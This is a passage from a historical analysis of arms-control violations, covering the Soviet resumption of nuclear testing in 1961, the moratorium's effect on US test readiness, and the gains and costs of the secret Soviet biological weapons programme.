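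Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, agreed that the Soviet Union led in weapons of tens of megatons. But he said the United States could build a bomb of 50 or 60 megatons for its B-52 bombers without more tests, and had seen no need for one. On missile defence, he thought that the two countries had comparable knowledge of high-altitude effects and that atmospheric tests would not solve the hardest problems, such as telling warheads from decoys. He also testified that American nuclear forces as a whole were clearly superior. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

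McNamara's argument about very large bombs is convincing, since the Soviet Union never deployed its own. His argument about missile defence is harder to assess because, although the United States had also carried out high-altitude tests by 1963, neither side could know exactly what the other had measured. If Stennis was right, the Soviet Union kept its lead in knowledge of weapons effects after losing its lead in the number of tests since the moratorium, as the theory predicted, whereas if McNamara was right, both leads ended at about the same time.

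### Missiles and bombers

Better warheads mattered less while the Soviet Union had so few ways to deliver them. In September 1961, as the tests began, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Nine days before the 30 October explosion, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said publicly that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike.

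By the Cuban missile crisis a year later, the Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles and about 150 long-range bombers. The United States had around 200 intercontinental missiles, more than 100 submarine-launched missiles and well over 1,000 bombers. The Soviet Union could narrow this gap only by building more missiles and bombers, not by testing, and building them took years.

The shortage of missiles may have made better warheads more attractive to Soviet planners. A country with 20 inaccurate missiles gains more from making each warhead more powerful than a country with hundreds does. But the new designs had to go into production and onto missiles, so the 1961 tests probably contributed more to the Soviet forces of the mid-1960s than to those that faced Kennedy over Berlin or Cuba.

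The American lead in missiles was also less useful than it appeared. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, observe that as the Soviet stockpile grew, it became clear that each country could devastate the other about equally easily. Seaborg had written to Kennedy in November 1961 that each side had, or soon would have, enough strategic weapons to destroy the other almost completely if they reached their targets. On that view, neither the Soviet gains in design nor the American lead in missiles mattered much unless one side could stop the other's weapons from arriving. The dispute about missile defence was therefore more important than the one about very large bombs.

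### The political costs

Resuming the tests angered governments and movements that the Soviet Union had been trying to win over. Leaders of 24 non-aligned countries were meeting in Belgrade at the time, and Time reported that even the most cautious of them criticised Moscow. A Nigerian trade union leader recalled that the Soviet Union had supported African protests against the French tests in the Sahara, and said the Soviet tests made nonsense of Moscow's claim to work for peace. On 27 October the United Nations General Assembly appealed to the Soviet government not to explode its 50-megaton bomb, but it went ahead three days later.

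It is less clear that this anger did the Soviet Union any lasting harm. Many of the same leaders in Belgrade later called for a summit between the two sides, which Time interpreted as pressure on the West to make concessions over Berlin. That was close to what Khrushchev had said he wanted. But the Western powers kept their position in Berlin, and in October 1961 Khrushchev dropped his deadline for settling the German question.

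Khrushchev also gave up an advantage. Until the moratorium ended in September 1961, the Soviet Union could keep the United States from testing by continuing to negotiate in Geneva, without admitting any inspectors. Rusk told the November meeting that the United States would not accept another moratorium without policing. He also doubted that it could now sign even its own draft treaty at once, because Congress might not ratify it. Sakharov's warning that the Americans would benefit was at least partly right, since the United States carried out 96 tests in 1962, more than in any earlier year.

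### What remains unknown

The declassified American reports do not show how large the Soviet gain was. The State Department's main volume leaves out the summary of the panel's January 1962 report. The full text is in a supplement, but censors removed most of the Soviet devices' weights and the passages comparing the devices with American ones. Those comparisons would show most directly which country had the better warheads.

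The panel was unsure about some of this. Weights were harder to infer than yields, and the January report stressed that the Soviet series was impressive in ways that did not depend on the weight estimates. In March 1963 the Air Force corrected the panel's February report because its yield-to-weight ratios did not match the weights it quoted. The panel also said repeatedly that the evidence did not show how the Soviet Union meant to use the devices.

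Russian sources fill some of these gaps. They describe the work on Novaya Zemlya during the moratorium, the design of the largest bomb and the trials of complete weapons, none of which the Americans could learn about from debris. But most of these accounts appeared during a few years of relaxed censorship, and Khalturin and colleagues write that restrictions gradually returned between 1996 and 1998. The sources also cover the devices the Soviet Union exploded in much more detail than the conclusions its scientists drew from the measurements.

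Khrushchev's memoirs suggest that he did not think the Soviet Union was ahead. He wrote that he had refused international inspectors during the test ban talks because they would have found the country in "a relatively weak position". This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states resist inspection partly to hide weakness.

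## What the test moratorium did to the laboratories that kept it

When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States could still explode a nuclear device underground at short notice, but it had given up most of what it needed to test in the atmosphere. Its first underground test came two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, though the early underground tests produced little data. Its first atmospheric test came almost eight months after the Soviet explosion, partly because of what it had given up during the moratorium and partly because Kennedy took months to decide on atmospheric testing.

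### An insider's account

Most of the detail in this section comes from *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), a history published by the US Department of Energy. William Ogle led the test division at the Los Alamos laboratory and was scientific deputy to the commanders of the Pacific tests. He drew on official files and interviewed more than 70 participants. The Department of Energy's *Historical Publications* catalogue calls the book the only detailed account by an insider.

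The book has an obvious bias. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ordered it at the suggestion of Robert Brownlee, who ran the commission's programme for staying ready to test, and meant it for people who might have to resume testing. Ogle died in 1984 before writing a planned chapter on lessons. Brownlee and three colleagues instead wrote an epilogue, which argues that the United States cannot safely do without tests. John Foster, who wrote the foreword, directed the Livermore laboratory in 1961 and had urged Kennedy to resume testing at once.

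Ogle's own narrative deserves more trust than the epilogue, because it records a good deal that weakens the case against the moratorium.

### Staff and test sites

Many testers welcomed the halt at first. They were tired after the rush of tests in 1958 and had a backlog of results to analyse.

Los Alamos and Livermore reacted differently. Livermore, then under Edward Teller, looked for any way to keep exploding nuclear devices. Its staff studied how to use them to dig harbours and canals, and how to detect underground tests. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought a test ban might benefit the United States. He saw little value in being able to test immediately. "What do a few months matter?" he asked, since a new design took about four years to get from test to stockpile.

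Both laboratories kept their testers busy with related work. The Los Alamos test division took over trials of nuclear rocket engines, which needed many of the same engineers and chemists. But the group that measured how fast a chain reaction grows inside a device split in two, and for some time Los Alamos was in danger of losing that skill. By 1961, morale was very poor in a group that had measured the inner workings of hydrogen bombs.

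Ogle writes that most of the experienced testers stayed through all 34 months of the moratorium. Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told a congressional panel in 1985 that the weapons programme had lost many people because of it. He may have meant designers as well as testers. For the testers, Ogle's account is more convincing, since he had managed many of them and his editors agree that the essential laboratory staff were available in September 1961.

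The armed forces lost much more. The Air Force Special Weapons Center, which supported the tests, shrank from about 1,000 people in 1958 to 14 in 1961. The army's presence at Eniwetok, the main Pacific test site, fell from about 1,000 people at the end of 1958 to 20 a year later. In August 1959 the government disbanded the scientific task group that had organised overseas tests for more than ten years. Its headquarters staff had collected each experimenter's requirements and combined them into a single plan for ships, aircraft and equipment. Ogle thought disbanding the group was possibly the most damaging decision of the moratorium. The joint military task force above it closed on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet announcement.

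Nevada did better. By August 1961 it had eight or ten underground sites that could take a full-scale test, and the rocket trials and detection research had kept its contractors, weather forecasters and radiation safety teams at work.

### What two presidents allowed

Eisenhower told the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department in August 1958 to stay able to test. He also wanted a smaller federal budget, and the commission cut its funds for weapons work by about $10 million.

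Officials' expectations about future treaties did more harm than the budget. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed to Khrushchev a ban that would at first cover only atmospheric tests. By then the White House, the Defense and State Departments and the AEC all expected any future American tests to take place underground or in space. They saw little reason to pay for a Pacific test site they might never use again. Late in 1959 Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates ordered his department's test preparations to stop on 1 January 1960, the first day the United States considered itself free to test.

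Under Kennedy, the main constraint on preparations for testing was the risk of publicity. In May 1961 General Betts, who ran the AEC's weapons division, warned that news of preparations might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith at Geneva. In June the commission approved limited work in Nevada and charged it to research on detecting earthquakes and explosions. In July, after reporters had toured the site and described tunnels meant for nuclear tests, Foster argued that the work could go faster because the secret was out. Betts replied that his instructions were to do nothing the press could pick up.

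Kennedy ordered preparations for underground tests in early August. Betts estimated in mid-August that perhaps four tests could go ahead with a reasonable chance of producing significant data. At the end of the month, the AEC had still not authorised the drilling of vertical test holes or bought the cable that would carry readings from the devices.

The moratorium left governments free to prepare for tests and did not require any of this secrecy. The Soviet government had also been preparing while it negotiated, but it did not have to worry about reporters visiting its test range.

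### How long the response took

| Date | American response | Time since the first Soviet explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 1961 | First underground test, with most of the data lost | 2 weeks |
| 16 September 1961 | First underground test with useful readings | 2 weeks |
| Late April 1962 | First atmospheric tests | almost 8 months |
| 8 July 1962 | First successful high-altitude test | 10 months |
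| Summer 1962 | Los Alamos able to get good data from underground tests | 9 to 12 months |
| 26 October 1962 | Success of a second important high-altitude test, on the fourth attempt | almost 14 months |

The first two tests belonged to Operation Nougat, the new underground series in Nevada. Betts told the laboratories on 31 August that meeting the schedule mattered more than the information they collected. Bradbury replied that his senior staff all thought this was "insane". Los Alamos could have fired its device on 10 or 11 September, but Kennedy wanted Livermore's test to go first, because observers outside the site were more likely to notice it.

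Livermore's test, code-named Antler, took place in a tunnel. A few minutes after the explosion, radioactive gas and debris began escaping from the entrance, and Livermore lost almost all its data. Staff had to abandon the whole tunnel system for a time. Los Alamos fired its device the next day at the bottom of a filled-in hole about 325 feet deep. Its instruments worked, but the debris sample was so radioactive that staff could remove only a little of it at first.

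Similar problems continued for months. In early 1962 Livermore was still getting little from its instruments, because tests kept contaminating its tunnels, and it began to use vertical holes as well. About 40 days after one test, Los Alamos had still not managed to drill down and recover a sample. It later cut the recovery time to nine days. By February Betts was worried that tired staff would make the tests dangerous, and the head of the AEC's Albuquerque office told him that the pace could not continue.

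The first American explosion came two weeks after the first Soviet one, but the United States took much longer to gain usable knowledge from underground tests, and the moratorium was partly to blame. American scientists had only begun to test underground shortly before the halt, and Ogle's editors note that they did little during it to work out better methods. Much of the money for new test sites went on tunnels, which Ogle thought were the wrong choice for developing weapons.

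### Why atmospheric tests took longer

An atmospheric series in the Pacific was a far larger undertaking than a test in a Nevada tunnel. Time reported that Operation Dominic, the series of 1962, had 12,000 men, 100 aircraft and 40 ships. Construction crews resurfaced two runways and built barracks and mess halls on Christmas Island, a British possession. Other teams set up 15 weather stations and 16 stations to record the effects of the explosions. Ogle, now scientific director of the new task force, told the magazine that such an operation normally took two years to set up and that they were doing it in four months.

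Two years was the normal time, so that figure does not measure how far the moratorium had set back testing. In September 1958, while Eniwetok was still fully staffed, a contractor estimated what it would cost to keep the site ready to resume full-scale tests on nine months' notice. Dominic began less than eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Ogle had argued in 1958 that the country should be able to start testing within three or four months of an order, and in 1962 the task force took about that long, with almost nothing in place at the outset.

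Four months of preparation for an opening in late April 1962 would have begun around December 1961. The three months before that were spent mostly on deciding whether to test in the atmosphere. In September Kennedy and the British offered the Soviet Union a ban on atmospheric tests, and the AEC's chairman did not ask Kennedy to approve new ones until 29 November. In February 1962 the AEC told the task force not to open the series before 1 April, the date already planned. In March Kennedy announced that the series would open in late April.

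Keeping Eniwetok open might not have helped much either. Ogle believed the United States would have used the site in 1961 and 1962, but he was not sure that the tests would have started sooner or that the laboratories would have learned more. He directed the operation and regretted losing the site, so his doubt is strong evidence against blaming the closure for the delay.

This evidence only partly contradicts Coe and Vaynman's assumption that an agreement does not slow the response. The United States lost staff and facilities for atmospheric testing because of the moratorium, but replaced them fairly quickly with money and improvisation. The losses may have delayed it by some weeks or months, but probably not by most of the eight months.

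The high-altitude tests over Johnston Island bore most directly on missile defence and took longest, ending in early November 1962. Two such tests in 1958 had produced only fragmentary data, and the moratorium had stopped American scientists from following them up. Two of the first three launch attempts in the new series failed. In one, the tracking radar lost the missile and the task force destroyed the warhead in flight. In the other, the missile broke up 59 seconds after launch and dropped debris on the island. These failures were mostly due to faults in the Thor missile and its tracking equipment, and the moratorium on nuclear explosions had not stopped anyone from launching missiles.

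### Safety experiments during the halt

Some experiments with nuclear materials continued during the moratorium. A fire or a crash might set off the ordinary explosive in a warhead, and designers wanted to be sure that an accidental detonation starting at a single point would not cause a significant nuclear explosion.

Los Alamos carried out eight very small underground experiments between 12 January and 11 February 1960, according to *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020). Such experiments, called hydronuclear, release some nuclear energy, but typically less than the chemical explosive around the nuclear material does. The 1960 experiments revealed safety problems in existing weapons and led the laboratories to correct them.

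The hydronuclear experiments released so little nuclear energy that it was debatable whether they counted as nuclear tests, but Eisenhower's pledge not to test had expired twelve days before the first one. The United States now interprets the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which it has signed but not ratified, as forbidding any nuclear yield, so it no longer does hydronuclear experiments.

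### Warheads without full tests

Small experiments could expose a safety problem, but they could not prove that a warhead would give its full yield. During the moratorium the laboratories certified some weapons they had never tested, because they trusted their theory and computer calculations. Thorn told Congress in 1985 that when the laboratories later tested these weapons, only some of them worked.

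The 1962 tests were partly meant to settle such doubts. Time listed proof tests of existing weapons, such as the W47 warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, among their main purposes. According to Ogle's editors, most or all of the weapons tested at Christmas Island worked well. But they warn against taking comfort from this, because underground tests later in the 1960s exposed more problems. They write that a large fraction of the American stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s if the moratorium had continued.

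The editors give no figures for this and do not name the weapons. Thorn was speaking against a test ban, and one of the editors, Donald Westervelt, co-wrote a 1987 report with him about the hydronuclear experiments. A reader can reasonably accept that some warheads failed, which embarrassed the laboratories that had certified them, and still doubt the claim about how much of the stockpile was at risk.

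Thorn's other example makes the general danger more believable. Years after the moratorium, Los Alamos designed a warhead for an important new strategic weapon and certified it for production. Someone then pointed out a combination of conditions that no test had covered. Most of the main participants thought another test was unnecessary, but the laboratory ran one and the warhead failed. Further tests confirmed that a replacement design worked. The designers were overconfident even when they could test freely, and a halt would have stopped them from finding the mistake.

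Soviet designers could not carry out full tests during the halt either, so undetected faults in American weapons did not necessarily put the United States behind. In July 1961 Bradbury and his colleague Carson Mark told Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, that there was no strong military urgency to resume testing. They thought new tests might double the yield of larger weapons for a given weight. They also expected substantial gains from tests of high-altitude effects, but pointed out that both countries were equally ignorant about those effects.

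A scientific panel appointed by Kennedy that summer also found no urgent need for any particular test, though it thought an indefinite halt unwise. Its members included Bradbury and Foster. Kennedy asked them to suppose that the Soviet Union was not cheating and would respond to American underground tests by testing in the atmosphere. Foster would still have resumed testing, but Bradbury would not have, because he thought the Soviet Union might then overtake the United States. The laboratories clearly had an interest in testing, but their staff did not all take the same view of the moratorium.

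### The safeguards of 1963

Washington's main conclusion from 1961 was that it should not again stop testing without paying to stay ready. When the Senate considered the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards, and the Kennedy administration promised to provide them:

- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- strong weapons laboratories
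- readiness to resume promptly the kinds of test that the treaty banned
- better monitoring of other countries' tests

The third, Safeguard C, was a direct response to the trouble the United States had resuming nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Air Force supplied aircraft to drop bombs, measure explosions and collect debris. A special wing at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico ran realistic exercises with laboratory staff who had worked on Dominic.

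The programme lasted about twelve years. As a return to atmospheric testing began to look less likely, the money went to other programmes, and even early supporters such as Senator Henry Jackson turned to more pressing matters. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard. The equipment became obsolete and the experienced staff moved on.

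The laboratories and the underground tests fared much better. They produced new weapons and new data every year, so they did not depend on the fear of another Soviet surprise. Kennedy had predicted in March 1962 that top scientists would not go on preparing for an experiment that might never happen. Ogle's editors similarly concluded from the moratorium that Nevada had been able to respond quickly because its people had other useful work, not because anyone had planned well for an emergency.

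In 1978 the Carter administration applied this idea to its own negotiations on a complete test ban. It decided that any ban should last only a limited time and allow experiments with small nuclear yields, partly to keep designers and testers in practice.

### Readiness since the last American test

The United States has not carried out a full-scale nuclear test since 1992. A directive that President Clinton signed in November 1993 requires it to be able to conduct one within two to three years of deciding to. Steeves notes that the Senate later approved a bill directing the Energy Department to be ready within 18 months. Even 18 months is more than twice as long as the government needed to organise Dominic.

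Steeves, an Air Force officer who wrote his study while on a fellowship at Los Alamos, doubted in 2020 that the United States could carry out its more complicated types of test within two to three years. The laboratories still experiment with plutonium in Nevada, without any nuclear yield, and use the results with computer models to check the stockpile. But many of the people who know how to run a full test have retired, and Las Vegas has grown much closer to the test site. The simplest test would be to explode a weapon from the stockpile in an existing shaft. That could demonstrate resolve to another government, but without elaborate instruments the laboratories would learn little from it, as happened with their first test after the moratorium, in September 1961.

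## What the Soviet Union got from its secret biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union built a biological arsenal when the United States and Britain had none, and it hid the scale of the work for about fifteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. It seems to have gained little from the arsenal. Its weapons in 1990 still used the kinds of microbe it had relied on before signing the convention, and it could not deliver them to most of the United States. No known concession or military success came from them.

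### How the evidence came out

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), spores had escaped from a production plant at a military institute, and the wind carried them over parts of the city and six villages beyond it. The Soviet government denied any link to weapons. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the complaints were harming the Biological Weapons Convention. The deaths drew suspicion to one institute but did not show outsiders how many others there were.

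The first insider to describe the programme was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Leningrad research institute belonging to Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work. He defected to Britain in 1989. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement prepared for the US Congress, gives the date as late October, but Zilinskas puts it in March. Kanatjan Alibekov, better known as Ken Alibek, defected in the autumn of 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and had earlier run one of its largest production plants.

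British and American teams first visited some of the sites in 1991, while the Soviet government still denied that the programme existed. In 1992, under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that there had been an offensive programme until March of that year. In September Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological facilities. Visits to other sites continued until 1994 and supported what the two governments already believed, but Russia kept the main military laboratories closed.

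### How reliable the evidence is

The fullest account of the programme is a joint history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which draws on interviews with former Soviet scientists and officials, scientists' memoirs, Russian press investigations and Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. The later studies cited here, which the two men wrote separately, rely on that book, so agreement between those studies is not independent confirmation.

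The Central Committee papers are the best evidence of what Soviet leaders knew. Leitenberg concludes from them that Mikhail Gorbachev certainly knew of the programme while he was denying it to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher. The papers are less reliable about the weapons themselves, because military officials habitually lied to the Politburo. A summary that Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, sent Gorbachev in May 1990 contained some false information.

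Most of the witnesses came from Biopreparat. They could describe their own laboratories well, but Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. Much of what they knew about the military side came from officers they worked with, sometimes in relaxed conversation. Pasechnik never read the memorandum that helped start the expanded programme, and his account of it relies on friends at the Academy of Sciences. The officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. The evidence is therefore much better on research than on plans for war.

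Alibek held a higher post than any other defector from the programme, but some of his claims are in dispute. The most important disputed claim is that the Soviet Union had biological warheads for its intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead. Alibek does not seem to have mentioned one when American officials first questioned him, and American intelligence does not believe one existed. Soviet engineers apparently started work on one in the 1970s and never finished. This matters to any estimate of the Soviet gain because, without missiles to carry them, the Soviet Union had no way to attack most American cities with biological weapons.

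These doubts do not affect the basic finding that the Soviet Union ran a large offensive programme after 1975, which Pasechnik, Alibek, the Central Committee papers, the foreign visitors and Yeltsin all support.

### Biopreparat and its partners

The expanded programme had four main parts. Between them, the 15th Directorate of the Soviet General Staff and the Military-Industrial Commission, the body that oversaw weapons development, supervised all four.

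| Body | Public purpose | Role in the programme | Access for foreigners after 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Protecting troops from disease and biological attack | Three main institutes and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea | Institutes still closed |
| Biopreparat | Civilian biotechnology | Research, development and reserve production plants | Opened through Western aid projects |
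| Ministry of Agriculture | Animal and plant health | Weapons against livestock and crops | Opened through Western aid projects |
| Ministry of Health | Public health | Supporting research, partly through institutes that studied plague | Plague institutes still closed in 2016 |

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all. Other lists include about 45 for Biopreparat alone, perhaps because they count factories that made civilian goods and would have switched to weapons only in wartime.

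Staff numbers are an even rougher guide to the weapons effort. Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, employed about 4,200 people, but only around 30 were cleared to know its offensive purpose. Local people were told that the institutes did civilian research, which made up about 15 per cent of the work. Most staff were told that the secret part was defensive. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought only a very naive person could have believed this.

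### What the programme inherited

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in 1928. After the Second World War it learned from captured Japanese scientists and from American publications, especially those of Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American wartime programme. Zilinskas lists nine agents that the Soviet Union had turned into weapons before the expansion of the early 1970s. A good part of what it had at the end of the Cold War therefore came from work done before any treaty prohibited it.

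By the late 1960s this older programme was making little progress. Domaradskij said the military command considered closing it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose rejection of genetics had been official doctrine until 1964, and few microbiologists understood the new molecular biology.

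The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo on science, argued that genetic engineering would produce new weapons and that the United States was likely to develop them. Colleagues credited him with saying that the party leadership would not pay for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is unsure that he said it, but reports that nearly all the scientists interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win the government over. Several believed he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted money and influence for his field. His main military ally, General Yefim Smirnov, had directed the older programme since the 1950s and had an obvious reason to want it saved.

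The Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. Its origins help to explain the results. Scientists who wanted modern laboratories and a general whose department was in trouble pressed hardest for the programme, and there is no sign that a field commander had asked for a weapon he lacked.

### What the new research delivered

The new laboratories were supposed to use genetic engineering to make microbes more dangerous and harder to treat than natural ones. Zilinskas lists 15 agents for this second period and nine for the first. But seven appear on both lists, and four of the eight new agents cause disease only in animals. The number of agents meant for use against people therefore grew slowly, from nine to eleven, or to thirteen if the two older agents missing from the second list were still in use.

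By this count, almost twenty years of work produced four new weapons for use against people. The count would not include improved versions of older weapons, which were the main purpose of the research. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had proof-tested 13 agents and their means of delivery by 1990, but its stockpiles still held only classical strains that had not been genetically modified. He also finds that almost every line of the new research followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969.

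The programme had a head start of roughly 18 years, from the decision of 1971 to Pasechnik's defection, but it put no genetically modified weapons into the stockpile in that time. The modified strains may have been close to military service, and some were apparently ready by 1990, just as the government began to destroy its stocks and the country began to break up. Another ten years might have produced a more impressive arsenal.

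The programme's largest achievement was its production capacity. At least seven or eight reserve plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. This latent capacity was unusual because the government had built it deliberately to make a banned weapon.

Delivery was the weakest part of the programme. The armed forces had spray equipment for perhaps only about 20 medium bombers, and bombs that scattered bomblets. Leitenberg concludes that neither could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the targets must have been in Europe, on its edges or in China.

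### Whether anyone planned to use the weapons

No outsider has seen a Soviet plan for using biological weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked about such plans in all their interviews with scientists, but none of the scientists had the clearance to know, so they offered educated guesses based on conversations with military colleagues.

Zilinskas develops these guesses for each kind of war that the General Staff expected. After an all-out nuclear exchange, contagious diseases might have killed many surviving Americans, helping the Soviet Union to recover first. In a war with fewer nuclear weapons, biological attacks on ports, airfields and depots might have disabled their defenders and left the buildings intact. In a purely conventional war, the Soviet Union would probably not have used biological weapons unless it was losing. Many of the scientists thought that the real target was China,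 whose huge population worried Soviet planners after the border fighting of 1969.

The Soviet Union could not deliver its biological weapons to most of North America, so they were poorly suited to attacking American survivors. The reserve plants also needed up to a year's warning, while the war that the General Staff feared most around 1970 would have begun and ended much faster than that. The aircraft and factories were better suited to a long war in Europe or Asia, though this is an inference from the equipment, not evidence of a plan.

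Secrecy may be part of the reason for the poor fit. Very few officers knew about the programme, and the organisations that normally helped decide what forces the country needed had little or no part in it. The people who could have asked how the weapons would reach their targets may not have known enough to do so.

### How much of an advantage it was

There is a serious case that the Soviet Union gained a great deal. It had the world's largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme, while its main rivals believed such weapons were on their way out and knew little about the programme's size until 1989. Zilinskas judges that every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for an attack, even without a nuclear war. Surprise would have made the weapons more effective, because doctors and commanders might have taken time to realise that an outbreak was deliberate. Even an arsenal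 that could reach only Europe and China could have killed very many people there.

This case depends on the weapons changing the outcome of a war that did not happen. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the same targets in Europe and China, would do their damage at once and did not risk spreading disease to its own troops. In the late 1960s, some Soviet officers argued that growing nuclear strength left no need for biological weapons. Biological weapons might have added something in a war where both sides held back their nuclear weapons, but a biological attack on NATO could easily have ended that restraint.

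The weapons were close to useless in peacetime because the Soviet Union could not threaten anyone with them without revealing that it had violated the convention. Zilinskas counts this loss of deterrent value as a disadvantage of the secrecy. Although the convention did not stop the Soviet Union from building the weapons, it made them much harder to benefit from.

The catch-up model predicted a long head start and a large lead that was hard to use. The record fits the long head start and the difficulty of using the lead well. The lead in stockpiles was as large as it could be, since the United States had none, but the lead in new kinds of weapon was smaller than 18 years of work might suggest. The model also does not cover how the lead ended. The United States never tried to catch up, and the gap narrowed because the Soviet government began destroying its own stocks in late 1989. By December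 1991, the programme's remaining assets were mostly knowledge, collections of microbes and factories.

Soviet science may have gained more than the armed forces did. Weapons funding paid for modern molecular biology, and a 1974 government decree extended the new methods to medicine, farming and industry. But a country can fund biology without breaking a treaty, so this benefit came from the spending rather than the violation.

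### What it cost the Soviet Union

The programme used scarce scientists, equipment and money, though nobody has published a reliable total. Besides the deaths at Sverdlovsk, it killed several Soviet citizens in the early 1970s, when smallpox escaped from an open-air test on the Aral Sea island. After the Sverdlovsk accident, the government closed the plant there and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

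Secrecy probably slowed the research too. The authorities split the work into small, separate parts, and scientists who do not know what a project is for, or what other institutes have found, are likely to repeat mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because there is no similar programme without such restrictions for comparison. The Soviet nuclear programme succeeded under heavy secrecy, but unlike the biological programme, it did not have to be hidden from most of the General Staff.

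The secrecy also weakened the government's control over the armed forces. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing destroying the stockpiles, because negotiators were making progress on a chemical weapons treaty that would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat repeatedly obtained postponements. Yeltsin had no more success. He promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme but never did, and he complained that his deputies could not find out what was going on.

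The programme did little diplomatic damage by comparison. Gorbachev had to lie repeatedly to governments whose goodwill he needed while his country was short of food and losing its allies. Yet those governments kept the matter private and went on signing other arms agreements with him.

### Why the United States had given up its weapons

President Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. He described the effects of biological weapons as unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable, and his government had concluded that the weapons were not militarily useful. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities. Britain had already given up its own weapons.

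The United States had decided before the convention that it was better off without biological weapons, so it did not lose an arsenal by complying. Without the convention, it would probably still have had no such weapons. The Soviet Union could have built the same programme legally, and might even have announced the weapons and used them to deter or threaten others.

The United States and its allies lacked a good defence against biological attack. The convention permits vaccines, detectors and other protective work, so they could have prepared without breaking it. They were poorly prepared because they did not know about the Soviet programme and assumed that few countries would want such weapons. Similarly, governments had given up more of America's readiness to test nuclear weapons than the moratorium required.

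The American and Soviet governments also chose a weak treaty. Britain's draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but according to Leitenberg, they removed both when they negotiated the final text. Inspectors might not have found everything, but Soviet leaders were alarmed in 1986 by the planned chemical inspections, which suggests that they took the risk of exposure seriously.

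Not everyone in Moscow was convinced that the United States was complying. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured the former American weapons laboratories, which were beginning to be converted to cancer research, and its leader, the health minister, complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet security officers told weapons scientists that the Americans were continuing in secret and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists thought this was crude propaganda, but others may have believed it.

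The American government had unwisely helped to spread the story that it kept a covert weapons programme. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the American programme still existed. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. The Soviet Central Committee approved the expansion of its own biological weapons programme a few months later.

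Going by the dates, the false messages could have influenced the Soviet decision. Leitenberg doubts that they did, because none of the officials and scientists he interviewed gave him reason to think so and the Central Committee papers do not mention the messages. Those papers begin in 1986, though, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971. Soviet intelligence also never located the supposed American programme, and its most senior officials must have had good reason to doubt that it existed. The messages may have mattered most as a convenient argument for people who already wanted the money.

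### How the compliant states responded

Iklé feared that governments would do little after detecting a violation, and in this case he was largely right. Between the Sverdlovsk deaths in 1979 and Pasechnik's defection ten years later, the United States mainly protested and made public accusations. It first reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the convention in January 1984. It did not resume making biological weapons. This was sensible if the weapons had little military value, but it also meant the Soviet Union did not have to fear the loss of American restraint, the sanction that Schelling thought had kept the test moratorium going.

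Pasechnik gave the two governments much better evidence, but in the spring of 1990 they still only asked Moscow privately to end the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Bush, Thatcher or their senior officials pressed Gorbachev or his foreign minister, without success. They did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was agreeing to German reunification and large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces. A public quarrel might have put those gains at risk. Iklé had warned that a government could value its wider policy more than punishing a violation, as these two did, though in 1990 the wider policy was worth a great deal.

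Pressure worked better after the Soviet Union collapsed. The American government got Yeltsin to admit to the programme, and further defections helped the United States and Britain secure the promise of access in September 1992. But the agreement also gave Russia the right to visit Western sites. Russian negotiators used this right to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas, and they insisted on settling definitions and procedures before any visit to their own military institutes. The talks ended in 1996 with those institutes still closed. President Clinton repeatedly raised the matter with Yeltsin, who had lost interest.

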